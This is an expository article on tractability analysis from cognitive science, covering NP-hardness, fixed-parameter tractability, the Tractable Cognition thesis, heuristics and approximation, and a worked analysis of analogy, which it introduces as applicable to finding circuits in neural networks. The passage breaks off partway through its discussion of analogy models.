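# Tractability analysis from cognitive science applied to the interpretation of neural networks

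## Background: levels of explanation and computational complexity

Tractability analysis is a way to find out whether anyone or anything could answer a given question with realistic amounts of time and memory. The analyst states the question precisely, leaves the method of answering it open, and works out mathematically how the time and memory required grow as the question gets bigger. Cognitive scientists took up the approach in the 1980s to test theories of the mind, reasoning that human thinking must be tractable (the Tractable Cognition thesis). In the 2020s, members of the same research community applied it to explaining minds and machines, and in particular to the search for the parts of an artificial neural network that are responsible for what the network does. If even a perfect investigator would need longer than the age of the universe to answer a question about a network, the investigator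 needs a different question, because better instruments will not help much.

### Networks and circuits

Most of the formal results concern one of the simplest kinds of network, the multi-layer perceptron. It is a feedforward network: numbers enter at one end, pass through successive layers of units and come out at the other end without ever looping back. The units go by the name of neurons, though each does only a little arithmetic. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces negative results by zero. With inputs x₁ to xₘ, weights w₁ to wₘ and bias b, the neuron then produces

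max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b),

and this number is its activation for that input. Multi-layer perceptrons also sit inside transformers, the architecture of today's language models, which is one reason why Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, chose them for analysis.

Anyone who has a neural network's files can read every weight and activation, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. But these values alone do not explain why the network calls one photograph a dog and another a wolf. Researchers in inner interpretability try to explain such behavior through the network's internal parts and operations. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this work from interpretability research that traces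 behavior to features of the input or the training data. It gives safety as a main motive, because someone who understands the mechanism may be able to predict what a model will do, remove harmful or false representations, or steer its decisions. Engineers might also use this knowledge to build cheaper or better models. Adolfi and colleagues add scientific uses, such as experiments on networks that serve as models of human language or vision.

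Much of this research is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons, with their connections, that a researcher proposes as responsible for some behavior. Researchers hope that a small subnetwork is responsible for a given capability, so that they can understand it and ignore the rest. The number of candidates makes this search difficult, because a network of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 neurons and a 302-digit number for 1,000.

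A huge number of candidates does not by itself show that a task is intractable. A list of 1,000 numbers has far more possible orderings than any computer could check, yet a laptop can sort it almost instantly. Tractability depends on whether some procedure can avoid the exhaustive search, and reasoning about all possible procedures requires first separating the task from the ways of doing it.

### Three levels of explanation

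We can describe a system that sorts numbered cards in three ways. We can describe what it does and why, which is to put any stack of cards in ascending order so that someone can find a card quickly later. We can describe how it does this. It might repeatedly pick out the lowest remaining card, or it might split the stack in two, sort each half and merge the halves. We can also describe what carries out these steps, which might be rollers and an optical reader, or a clerk at a desk.

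In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr proposed that a theory of a cognitive system should ideally describe it at three levels: the computational level (what the system computes, and why), the algorithmic level (what procedure it uses) and the implementation level (what physical parts carry out the procedure). A description at the computational level gives a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that pairs every possible input with an output. The level's name is unfortunate, because such a description leaves out the steps of the computation.

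*Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003), a dissertation on complexity theory for psychologists, explains that the levels are more or less independent. Many procedures compute the same function, and many devices can run the same procedure. The function alone implies something about how much computation is needed, but the amount also depends on the procedure. To sort 1,000 cards, the card sorter needs 499,500 comparisons if it picks out the lowest remaining card each time, but fewer than 9,000 if it splits and merges.

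But no procedure that sorts by comparing pairs of cards, including any not yet invented, can guarantee a sorted stack of a thousand cards in fewer than 8,530 comparisons. The cards can arrive in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 different orders, and the procedure has to tell all of them apart. In the worst case, each comparison rules out at most half of the orders still possible.

Complexity theorists define the complexity of a function by the fastest procedure that computes it correctly on every input. A proof that a function is hard therefore applies to every such procedure, on any device that could run it. The proof does not cover a procedure that gets some inputs wrong, because that procedure computes a different function. Changing the hardware also makes little difference. According to the Invariance thesis, which van Rooij describes as widely accepted, the time that any two reasonable computing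 machines need for the same problem differs by at most a polynomial factor. Neural networks count as reasonable machines, but a machine that could run arbitrarily many computations in parallel would not.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Complexity theorists call such a function a computational problem. It specifies what the solver receives and must return, but not the method. Van Rooij's running example is Vertex Cover. The input is a graph (points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them) and a whole number k. The task is to choose at most k vertices so that every edge has a chosen vertex on at least one end, or to report that no such choice exists. *Parameterized Algorithms* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016) presents the problem as a story about a bar. The guard at the door knows which pairs of guests will fight if both get in. The management allows at most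 k rejections, and the guard must work out whether that is enough to prevent every fight.

A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of size n stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. By default, "tractable" means solvable in polynomial time. Theorists draw the line there because exponential functions such as 2ⁿ, the number of subsets of n things, grow much faster than polynomials such as n². On a machine that performs 10,000 steps a second, with an input of size 50, n² steps take a quarter of a second and 2ⁿ steps take about 35 centuries. In the same time, a machine a hundred times faster could complete 2ⁿ steps only for inputs six or seven units larger. The line is rough, since a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but useless. However, van Rooij notes that problems with polynomial-time procedures typically have small exponents.

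Besold and Robere (2013) argue in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* that growth rates matter even for finite systems such as brains and computers, because they limit the size of the instances these systems can solve comfortably. If the resources required grow very quickly with instance size, a finite system can comfortably solve only small instances.

These are worst-case measures. A problem counts as solvable in polynomial time only if a single procedure stays within the bound on every input that the definition allows. The guard's job is trivial on a night when nobody wants to fight, but the problem still counts as hard because of other nights. Worst-case analysis shows what researchers can count on without further assumptions about the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues adopt it because so little is known about the inputs that interpretability researchers will face. A hardness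 proof does not establish how often hard inputs occur.

Some answers are hard to find but quick to check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use Sudoku as an example, since filling in the grid can take an evening but checking a finished one takes seconds. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that a polynomial-time procedure can verify. For Vertex Cover, the evidence is the list of guests to turn away. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved that NP contains any others.

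Theorists can prove that one problem is at least as hard as another by using a reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Van Rooij works through a reduction from Vertex Cover to Dominating Set, where the task is to choose at most k vertices so that every other vertex has a neighbor among them. The reduction adds a new vertex for every edge, joins it to both ends of that edge, and keeps k the same. The new vertices are needed because the two problems can have different answers on the same graph. In a triangle, one vertex is a neighbor of both the others, but covering the three edges takes two vertices.

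If a set of vertices covers every edge of the old graph, then every new vertex has a neighbor in the set, and so does every old vertex outside it, provided the old graph has no isolated vertices. Conversely, if a set dominates the enlarged graph, any new vertex in it can be swapped for one end of its edge, and every vertex it dominated will still be dominated. Once the set contains only old vertices, each new vertex must have a neighbor in the set, so each edge of the old graph has an end in it. The two questions therefore always have the same answer, and a fast procedure for Dominating Set would, through this translation, give a fast procedure for Vertex Cover.

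A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook proved the first NP-completeness result in 1971 for Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. After that, reducing a known NP-hard problem to a new one was enough to prove the new one NP-hard, and Vertex Cover followed in 1972. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. One of them is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A fast procedure for any of these problems would give a fast procedure for all of them.

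NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists think P ≠ NP, and recent results have changed opinion only slightly. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. After that result, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives P ≠ NP a probability of 96 percent. The figure had dropped from 97 to 95 when the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that Satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables even for very restricted formulas.

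That refutation affects how one reads the older literature. In 2003 van Rooij could take a problem's NP-hardness as very strong evidence that every procedure for it needs exponential time, but this inference is no longer safe. NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time procedures, assuming P does not equal NP, and many running times fall between polynomial and exponential.

Two classes related to NP also appear in the study of neural networks. The class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-p-2"), one step above NP, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every possible case?" The class #P ("sharp P") contains problems where the task is to count the solutions.

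### Parameters

The analysis so far describes an input only by its size, n. Real inputs also have structure, and sometimes one aspect of the input accounts for all the difficulty. Suppose the bar expects 1,000 guests and the management accepts ten rejections, so that n = 1,000 and k = 10. Trying every subset of the guests would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts. Trying only the groups of ten reduces this to about 2.6 × 10²³, but a computer that checked a billion groups every second would still need about eight million years.

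Cygan and colleagues describe a much faster search. The guard picks any two guests who would fight. One of them has to stay out, so the guard tries rejecting the first and, if that fails, the second. Either way, nine rejections remain, and the guard repeats the step with another pair who would still fight. After ten rounds no rejections are left, so the search splits into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. If each branch takes about one pass through the guest list, the total is 2ᵏ × n, or roughly a million steps. Cygan and colleagues also count the work of reading the conflicts, which multiplies the total by k, giving about ten million steps. A laptop can do that in a fraction of a second.

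Vertex Cover is as NP-hard as it ever was. The search is fast because the explosive part of the cost depends on k alone, and k is ten. A parameter is any measurable aspect of the input that one singles out in this way. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for a parameter k if some procedure solves it in time

f(k) × nᶜ,

where f is any computable function of k, however steep, and c is a constant that depends on neither k nor n. Checking all groups of size k takes time on the order of nᵏ, and that does not qualify, because k sits in the exponent of n. For a parameter fixed at ten, n¹⁰ is technically polynomial. It is also 10³⁰ when n is 1,000.

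A fixed-parameter tractable problem can still be impractical to solve. With k = 20 the guard's search already takes a billion steps, and with k = 100 it is infeasible. *The Parameter Report* (Komusiewicz et al.) gives two conditions for practical use: k must be small on real-world inputs, and f must not grow too quickly. Mathematicians can establish f, but whether k is small is an empirical question. Taking the size of the whole input as the parameter makes every problem in NP fixed-parameter tractable, but this has no practical use.

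For some parameters, no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm seems to exist. The branching method for Vertex Cover fails on the similar problem Dominating Set, because an edge has only two ends to try, while a vertex that needs a chosen neighbor may have hundreds of candidates, so the number of branches can grow with n. With k as the parameter, Dominating Set is W[1]-hard. W[1] is a class of parameterized problems that contains all the fixed-parameter tractable ones. By analogy with NP-hardness, a problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it. The reduction must run in time f(k) × nᶜ, and the new parameter may depend only on the old one. A W[1]-hard problem is therefore not fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT and W[1] are the same class.

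Theorists have generally assumed that the classes are different, an assumption Besold and Robere compare to P ≠ NP. It has less support now that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies it, has been refuted. The classes could still be different, because the assumption does not imply the hypothesis.

W[1]-hardness, unlike NP-hardness, is defined relative to a parameter, so a problem that is W[1]-hard for one parameter can be fixed-parameter tractable for another. For example, finding k people in a network who are all friends with one another is W[1]-hard when the parameter is k. The same problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is d, the largest number of friends that anyone in the network has. Every group of mutual friends consists of a person and some of that person's friends, so an algorithm needs to check at most 2ᵈ sets of friends for each of the n people. In a village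 where nobody has more than 15 friends, that is at most 32,768 sets per villager. The same algorithm is impractical on Facebook, where some people have thousands of friends.

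## The thesis that human thinking must be tractable

### From bounded rationality to tractable functions

Before cognitive scientists took up complexity theory, they had only a lenient test of whether a theory of the mind was computationally possible. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that it cannot compute every function. According to van Rooij, early cognitive scientists required only that such a machine be able to compute the functions in their theories. A function can pass this test even if it takes a trillion years to compute.

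Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued from the 1950s onward that human rationality is bounded. People decide with limited time, memory and computing power, so a theory in which they weigh every option cannot be right.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how much computation one such theory would require. Philosophers often model a rational person as someone whose beliefs are all consistent. A simple way to check consistency is with a truth table, which has one line for every combination of true and false beliefs, or 2ⁿ lines for n independent beliefs. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagines a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the big bang, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines by now, but 138 beliefs require more than 3 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak roughly estimates that an adult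 knows 100,000 facts, far more than this method could check.

Faster methods than truth tables exist, but checking beliefs for consistency is the Satisfiability problem, so if P ≠ NP, no method does it in polynomial time for every set of beliefs. Cherniak calls mental mechanisms that no brain could run "impossibility engines". He thinks researchers kept proposing them because they worked out their models on tiny examples and assumed the models would scale up.

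Other researchers came to similar conclusions about particular abilities. The computer scientist Hector Levesque accepted in 1988 that general logical reasoning is intractable, and proposed adjusting the logic until it describes something people could do. The vision researcher John Tsotsos proved that visual search is intractable when knowledge of the target does not guide it. In *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990), Tsotsos notes that biological systems still search scenes remarkably well, and infers that they must be solving an easier version of the problem.

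In 2001 Marcello Frixione argued that people compute only functions for which a polynomial-time procedure exists. Van Rooij's dissertation separated this precise version from the general idea, which it named the Tractable Cognition thesis. The later article *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (Van Rooij, 2008) defines it as the claim that human cognitive capacities "are constrained by computational tractability".

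### The argument and its premises

The argument for the thesis has three premises:

1. To have a cognitive capacity, such as recognizing faces, is to compute a function from inputs to outputs by some step-by-step process.
2. The process happens in a brain, where every step takes time and space is limited.
3. People really do have the capacity. They produce the outputs that the function requires, over the whole range of inputs that it covers.

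Nothing with a brain's time and memory could compute an intractable function over that whole range. So a theory on which people compute such a function either has the wrong function or leaves out some restriction on the inputs.

Van Rooij explicitly lists the first two premises as assumptions. The premise that people succeed is easier to overlook, but the argument fails without it. Nobody can find the shortest route through 1,000 cities by looking at a map, so the NP-hardness of that problem raises no question about how the mind works. But people can see, so a proof that vision, as a theory describes it, is NP-hard counts against that theory.

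How far people succeed is an empirical question, and the evidence always comes from a limited sample of inputs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on computational complexity, people cope "competently but fallibly" in many domains that contain NP-hard problems, so any computational explanation of this ability must allow for situations in which it breaks down. If it does break down, premise 3 is false of the general function, and the theorist has to find a narrower function that fits what people can do.

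Some critics argue that tractability cannot be a limit on the mind, because people effortlessly do things that current models describe as intractable. Van Rooij replies that such a task is intractable only if the model describes it correctly. Someone who accepts both of the critics' premises should conclude that the model specifies the wrong function or that the analyst is using the wrong definition of "tractable", while someone who rejects them has no reason to trust the model. This reply seems right, but it means that observing people succeed at a task could never count against the thesis by itself.

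Researchers disagree about what to do with a theory that fails the test. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater abandoned logic-based theories of everyday reasoning because checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. Van Rooij considers this an overreaction, because one hardness result cannot discredit a whole framework and the Bayesian framework that Oaksford and Chater prefer also produces intractable functions. Levesque and Tsotsos kept their frameworks and revised the function, which van Rooij thinks is the only sensible response. Others, such as the philosopher Paul Thagard, keep the intractable function and suppose that people compute it by inexact shortcuts.

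Researchers can use the thesis to rule out candidate theories before testing them, which helps most when the theories are about processes that nobody can observe directly. They still need experiments to test the theories that remain.

### Polynomial time or fixed parameters

Applying the thesis requires a definition of "tractable". Frixione and most others defined it as solvable in polynomial time, and van Rooij calls the resulting version the P-Cognition thesis. Some researchers would be stricter. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt wrote in 1999 that anything beyond a quadratic number of steps already looked excessively complicated for a mind.

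Van Rooij thinks that P-Cognition is too strict, and that psychologists who apply it risk throwing out true theories. Kube's published reply to Tsotsos illustrates this risk. In the version of visual search that Tsotsos analyzed, each pixel of the image has two scores, one for how much it differs from the target and one for how well it correlates with the target. The question is whether some set of pixels has a low enough total difference and a high enough total correlation. Tsotsos wrote that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Kube described a procedure that builds up the best totals one pixel at a time. Its running time is proportional to the square of the number of pixels, multiplied by the largest brightness value. For 10,000 pixels and brightness values up to 256, that is about 26 billion steps, whereas a procedure that took 2ⁿ steps for n pixels would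 need a number of steps 3,011 digits long.

The problem is still NP-hard because its definition allows astronomically large brightness values, which can be written in only a few hundred digits. Eyes don't have to deal with values that large, and the problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the largest brightness value is the parameter.

Van Rooij's alternative, the FPT-Cognition thesis, holds that people compute only functions that are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. Every function that satisfies P-Cognition also satisfies this thesis, so the change admits more theories and excludes none. Researchers who already find polynomial time too generous may object to this, although a procedure that is not polynomial can be faster than one that is. With k = 10, for example, a procedure that takes 2ᵏ + n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps once n reaches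 33.

P-Cognition also implies that the brain cannot run any procedure that takes more than polynomial time, although some running times between polynomial and exponential are modest. For example, a procedure that takes 2^√n steps needs only about a million steps when n is 400.

Van Rooij does not define "small in practice", and what counts as small depends on the procedure and on how quickly people do the task. Suppose that a brain performs 10,000 steps a second and that the procedure takes 2ᵏ × n steps, with n = 100. If k is 10, the computation takes about ten seconds. If k is 20, it takes almost three hours, which is far too long to explain how someone understands a sentence. So a theorist who relies on FPT-Cognition has to name the parameter and give psychological evidence that it stays small enough whenever people do the task. Sometimes this is easy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive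 Science gives the example of checking whether a set of sentences is consistent, which is infeasible in general but easy for any set small enough to fit in a person's working memory.

The extra freedom makes FPT-Cognition harder to use against a theory than P-Cognition. A defender of the theory can answer a hardness proof by saying that some parameter nobody has measured is probably small. Van Rooij presents the thesis as a reason to study the parameters and does not claim that it is a litmus test.

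*Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on categorization, semantic processing and social reasoning, and reports several cases in which P-Cognition fails but the fixed-parameter version holds. In one case, from social reasoning, the tasks that people find harder are not the ones that complexity theory ranks as harder. That mismatch refutes neither version, since both are about which functions people can compute at all, but it suggests that complexity classes are a poor guide to how difficult a task will feel.

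### Objections about the brain

Complexity theorists usually prove their results for Turing machines, and a brain does not look much like one. To apply these results to brains, cognitive scientists rely on two assumptions. The first is the Church–Turing thesis, which *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* explains as the claim that a Turing machine can solve any problem that some mechanical procedure can solve. This thesis places no limit on how long the computation takes, so questions of tractability require a second assumption, that no physical system on a human scale is exponentially faster than a Turing machine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, and it serves the same purpose as the Invariance thesis.

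Neither assumption is a theorem. According to the encyclopedia, quantum mechanics is the only likely source of exceptions to the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, and the brain is too large and too warm for quantum effects to matter to cognition. A few theorists disagree. They would have to replace ordinary complexity theory with quantum complexity theory, but would still need an account of which functions are too hard. The reply to the objection succeeds for anyone who accepts that quantum effects don't matter to cognition.

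Other critics deny that the brain computes anything. Some mean only that it does not manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as early AI programs did. Their view is compatible with the thesis, because van Rooij also counts neural networks and many dynamical systems as computing. Others think that the purpose of some cognitive systems is to cycle through states indefinitely without producing an output. Van Rooij concedes that complexity analysis does not apply to such systems. But even critics who reject computation entirely can use the thesis, because if nobody can find tractable functions that fit human abilities in the long run, that will be evidence for their view.

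Noise in the brain does not remove this limit either. A "nondeterministic" machine in complexity theory can solve every problem in NP quickly because, by definition, it succeeds if any one of its possible guesses is right. A brain with unreliable neurons is not such a machine, because it has to make an actual guess, and its chance of making the right one may be minuscule.

Another objection is that brains do an enormous number of things at once, whereas the standard Turing machine does one thing at a time. But S processors working in parallel can at best divide the time by S. Cherniak puts the human cortex at 10 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10¹³ synapses. On the very generous assumption that every synapse is a separate processor, a search that takes 2ⁿ steps could handle inputs only about 45 units larger than a single processor could in the same time. Each further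 unit of input would require twice as many processors, and the brain would soon run out of room for them.

### Objections about the inputs

Some critics say that many tasks have small inputs, in which case forty-five extra units would be plenty. Van Rooij agrees. When the whole input is small, its size can serve as the parameter, and the task is tractable under FPT-Cognition. Supporters of P-Cognition would not worry about such a task either. But many inputs are not small. Someone who learns a surprising fact may have to fit it in with a great deal of what they already believe, and Cherniak's ideal computer could not check even 138 beliefs by truth table. The objection therefore works only for some tasks, and whoever raises it has to show that the inputs are small enough for the task in question.

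The objection that worst cases are rare is harder to answer. Theorists deliberately construct the difficult inputs in a hardness proof. For example, they have proved that certain questions about how many lines a Tetris player can complete with a given sequence of blocks are hard in the worst case, even when the answer is allowed a sizable error. They did this by translating logic problems into sequences of blocks, but actual players get random sequences. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, the proof therefore does not show how hard it is for a human brain to play nearly optimally with the blocks that players normally receive.

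One of van Rooij's several replies is that the average case is often about as bad as the worst. Finding a particular number in an unsorted list of n numbers takes n checks in the worst case and about n/2 on average. Finding a particular subset of n things by going through all the subsets takes 2ⁿ steps at worst and half that on average, which is still exponential. But both are blind searches, in which nothing about the input indicates where to look, so they do not show what happens when the inputs have structure that a brain could exploit.

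A better reply is that if the hard inputs never occur, then people are computing a restricted function, which has its own worst case. The theorist should therefore state the restriction and analyze the restricted function. That is good advice, but it means the original hardness proof no longer shows that the theory is false. The proof shows only that the theory's author needs to describe the inputs people face, and the function restricted to those inputs may turn out to be easy to compute.

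Critics who prefer average-case analysis have a similar problem, because they need to know how likely people are to encounter each input, and nobody knows this for most everyday tasks. Theorems about average cases are also much harder to prove. The dispute therefore remains open, and researchers can settle it only task by task, with evidence about the inputs.

### Heuristics

Many psychologists instead respond to a hardness result by keeping the intractable function and proposing that people compute it with a heuristic, a fast procedure that does not always return the right output. For example, Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner noted that finding the best match between the two sides of an analogy is NP-hard on Gentner's theory. They concluded that a plausible mental process must either handle only trivial cases, which they found unacceptable, or risk returning a worse match.

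*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) argues that it is inconsistent to explain how people compute an intractable function f by saying that they use a heuristic H that sometimes gets f wrong. H exactly computes some function g, which pairs every input with whatever H returns. Since H makes mistakes, f and g differ on some inputs. For those inputs, the theory of what people compute predicts the output of f, while the theory of how they compute it predicts the output of g, and the two predictions cannot both be right. H also cannot explain how people arrive at the output of f in these cases, because H does not produce it.

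Dropping f and saying that people compute g makes the theory consistent, but it becomes a theory of a different ability from the one the psychologist set out to explain.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that if H is fast and the function is NP-hard, H must go wrong on infinitely many inputs, assuming P ≠ NP. Suppose it went wrong on only finitely many. A programmer could put those inputs in a table with their correct answers, and have the procedure check the table before running H. The result would be a polynomial-time procedure that is always right, which is impossible for an NP-hard function if P ≠ NP. However, the proof doesn't show how common the errors are. They might be a tiny fraction of all inputs, and a person might never meet one. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether H's mistakes are too rare to matter, which is the same question that the argument about worst cases raises.

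The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposes that people have a toolbox of fast heuristics, each of which works well in a different environment. A person could run all of these heuristics quickly. But even if, for every input, at least one of them gave the right answer, the person would still have to recognize which answer was right. If this could also be done quickly, the toolbox as a whole would compute f exactly in polynomial time, which is again impossible if f is NP-hard and P ≠ NP.

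Supporters of the toolbox can reply that evolution gave people the right tools for the situations they meet. In 2020, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues examined this appeal to evolution, along with the similar proposals that people make the best use of limited computing resources and that the mind consists of many specialized modules. They argue that each proposal only moves the intractability from the thinker to the evolutionary process that must have produced such a thinker.

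Another common suggestion is that people avoid intractability by settling for answers that are good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues use variants of Satisfiability to show that this need not help. The formula in Satisfiability is usually a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all be true together. One variant asks only for a yes-or-no answer that beats a coin toss by some fixed margin on every formula. But anyone with a fast procedure for this could run it many times and take the majority answer, which would almost always be right, so theorists do not expect such a procedure to exist. Another variant asks only for a satisfactory number of true clauses. This is also intractable in general, because the number required may be all of them.

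A task that demands a perfect answer can still be tractable. If no clause has more than two variables, a polynomial-time procedure correctly decides whether any formula can be satisfied. Making as many of these short clauses true as possible is intractable, but the task becomes tractable if a fairly small number of true clauses is enough. Intuition is a bad guide here, so a theorist who revises a function to make it tractable has to prove that the revision worked. Van Rooij and colleagues approve of Cherniak's proposal that people make only some of the sound inferences available to them, because the proposal changes the function and not just the procedure. They add that nobody has yet shown the new function to be tractable.

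Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) argue that the tractability requirement also applies to the claim that people merely behave as if they computed f. If people's behavior matches f across all its inputs, some process in the brain has to produce the matching outputs, and that process needs time.

This reasoning works against a theorist who wants to keep both f and H. It is much weaker against one who says that people compute g and uses f only as a standard for judging their performance. Van Rooij grants that such a standard must be sound but need not be tractable, but doubts that it makes sense to measure people against something no physical system could achieve.

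### Approximation

Unlike a mere heuristic, an approximation algorithm comes with a guarantee about how far its output can be from the right one. Supporters of Bayesian models, in which people reason by the rules of probability, often accept that exact Bayesian reasoning is intractable and suggest that the mind approximates it.

In their 2011 letter *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij test this suggestion on a computation that many such models include. The input is a set of observations, a set of hypotheses and a network that encodes how their probabilities depend on one another. The task is to find the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses. A doctor who wants to know which combination of diseases best accounts for a patient's symptoms faces a problem of this form. The task is NP-hard, and so is finding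 a combination whose probability is close to the maximum. Even finding a combination with a probability of at least q is NP-hard, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

Kwisthout and colleagues do not deny that minds approximate, but they argue that approximation alone does not guarantee tractability. They explain that modelers' approximation algorithms run fast and give good results only on restricted kinds of input, for which the computation is tractable. If the network is close enough to a tree, for instance, a fast procedure can find the most probable combination exactly. The model is then tractable because of the network's shape, and the modeler should say so and give reasons to think that the networks in people's heads have this shape.

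For some other NP-hard problems, approximation does help. The guard at the bar could find two guests who would fight, turn both away, and repeat this until none of the remaining guests would fight. This is fast, and the guard never turns away more than twice as many people as necessary, because at least one of each pair had to stay out anyway. So psychologists have to check separately for each intractable function whether people could approximate it.

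The answer can also depend on what "approximate" means. Thagard's theory of coherence says, roughly, that people accept and reject beliefs so as to satisfy as many as possible of the constraints between them. Suppose that a fast procedure always came within three beliefs of the best solution. With 100 beliefs, only 166,751 solutions differ from its answer in at most three beliefs, so we could find the best one by checking them all. For any fixed number of errors, the number of solutions to check grows only polynomially with the number of beliefs. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that, if P ≠ NP, no fast procedure can always come within a fixed number of beliefs of the best solution.

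Thagard had nevertheless reported effective approximation algorithms for the same theory, and the two claims are compatible. A solution can satisfy almost as many constraints as the best one and still differ from it on most of the beliefs. Such a solution may be good enough if the theory is meant to predict how coherent people's beliefs are, but not if it is meant to predict which beliefs they hold.

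In *Approximating Bayes*, the philosopher Arnon Levy (2025) raises a more basic doubt about what it means to say that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another. Levy considers three interpretations and finds problems with each. Van Rooij (2003) avoids some of this difficulty by advising theorists to decide first how much error the task permits and then write that into the function. The mind would then compute the new function exactly, and a complexity theorist could work out whether it is tractable.

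## How fixed-parameter analysis is applied to a cognitive model

A theorist who blames a theory's intractability on some parameter has to prove that the theory is tractable when that parameter is small. Van Rooij's dissertation introduced tools for this and tried them out on theories of coherence, of choosing a set of options, of prediction from yes-or-no cues and of visual matching. Cognitive scientists have since used the tools on other theories, in roughly these steps:

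1. State the theory as a computational problem: what people start from, and what they end up with.
2. Prove that the problem is NP-hard without restrictions on the input.
3. List the parameters of the input that might be responsible.
4. For various sets of these parameters, prove either that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable or that it is W[1]-hard.
5. For each tractable set, find out whether its parameters stay small in the situations where people do the task quickly.
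6. If they do, restrict the theory to those situations and test whether people get slower or make more mistakes as the parameters grow. If they don't, look for other parameters or change the function.

Analysts study sets of parameters because one small parameter is often not enough. Ten parameters form 1,023 different sets, but two inheritance rules save most of the work:

- If a problem is hard for a set of parameters, it is hard for every subset of that set. Dropping a restriction only lets in more inputs, which cannot make the problem easier.
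- If a problem is tractable for a set of parameters, it is tractable for every larger set that contains it. Adding a restriction only removes inputs.

"Hard" here means not fixed-parameter tractable, on the assumption that FPT and W[1] are different classes.

### Analogy as a computational problem

Researchers have applied fixed-parameter analysis in unusual detail to Structure-Mapping Theory, Gentner's 1983 theory of analogy. A standard example compares the solar system with Rutherford's model of the atom. A description of the solar system contains two objects, the sun and a planet, and several relations between them. The sun attracts the planet and has the greater mass, and together these facts cause the planet to revolve around the sun. In the atom, the nucleus attracts the electron because their charges have opposite signs, and the electron revolves around the nucleus.

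According to the theory, people who see the analogy match the sun with the nucleus, the planet with the electron, and each relation with a relation of the same name, though quantities such as mass and charge can match under different names. Each element has at most one match, and two relations can match only if the things they relate also match. The best mappings that obey these rules preserve relations between relations, such as one fact causing another. A student who finds such a mapping can guess that attraction also explains why the electron revolves.

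In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008) state this as a computational problem. The input is two descriptions, each made up of objects and relations, and the output is the best mapping between them. Two descriptions with six elements each have 13,327 possible mappings, and two with 18 elements each have more than the number of seconds since the big bang.

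Tony Veale and Mark Keane proved in 1997 that the problem is NP-hard. A simple reduction from the problem of finding k mutual friends in a social network shows why. One description contains k people and states that each pair is friends. The other describes the whole network, with one fact for every friendship. Neither description contains relations between relations, so the best mapping matches the most friendships. It matches every friendship in the small description exactly when the network contains k mutual friends. A fast procedure for finding the best analogy would therefore find groups of mutual friends.

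In the instances that the same reduction produces, one of the two descriptions is small whenever k is small, each relation has only two arguments, no relation is nested inside another, and there is only one kind of relation. Finding k mutual friends is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter, so finding the best analogy stays hard even when all of these quantities are small. By the inheritance rule for subsets, it also stays hard when only some of them are. Limiting relations to two arguments therefore would not make analogy tractable. This rules out one explanation for tractability, based on psychologists' evidence that working memory limits how many arguments a person can handle in one relation.

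### Why some analogies are harder than others

In 1989 Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner published the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds these mappings. It took longer to compare a composer with a general than to compare the solar system with the atom. The composer controls an orchestra that includes percussion, and the general controls an army that includes artillery. The descriptions are about the same size, with 11 elements each for the solar system, the composer and the general, and 9 for the atom. But the description of the solar system nests relations four levels deep, while those of the composer and the general don't nest them at all, and the programmers suspected that this flatness slowed the program.

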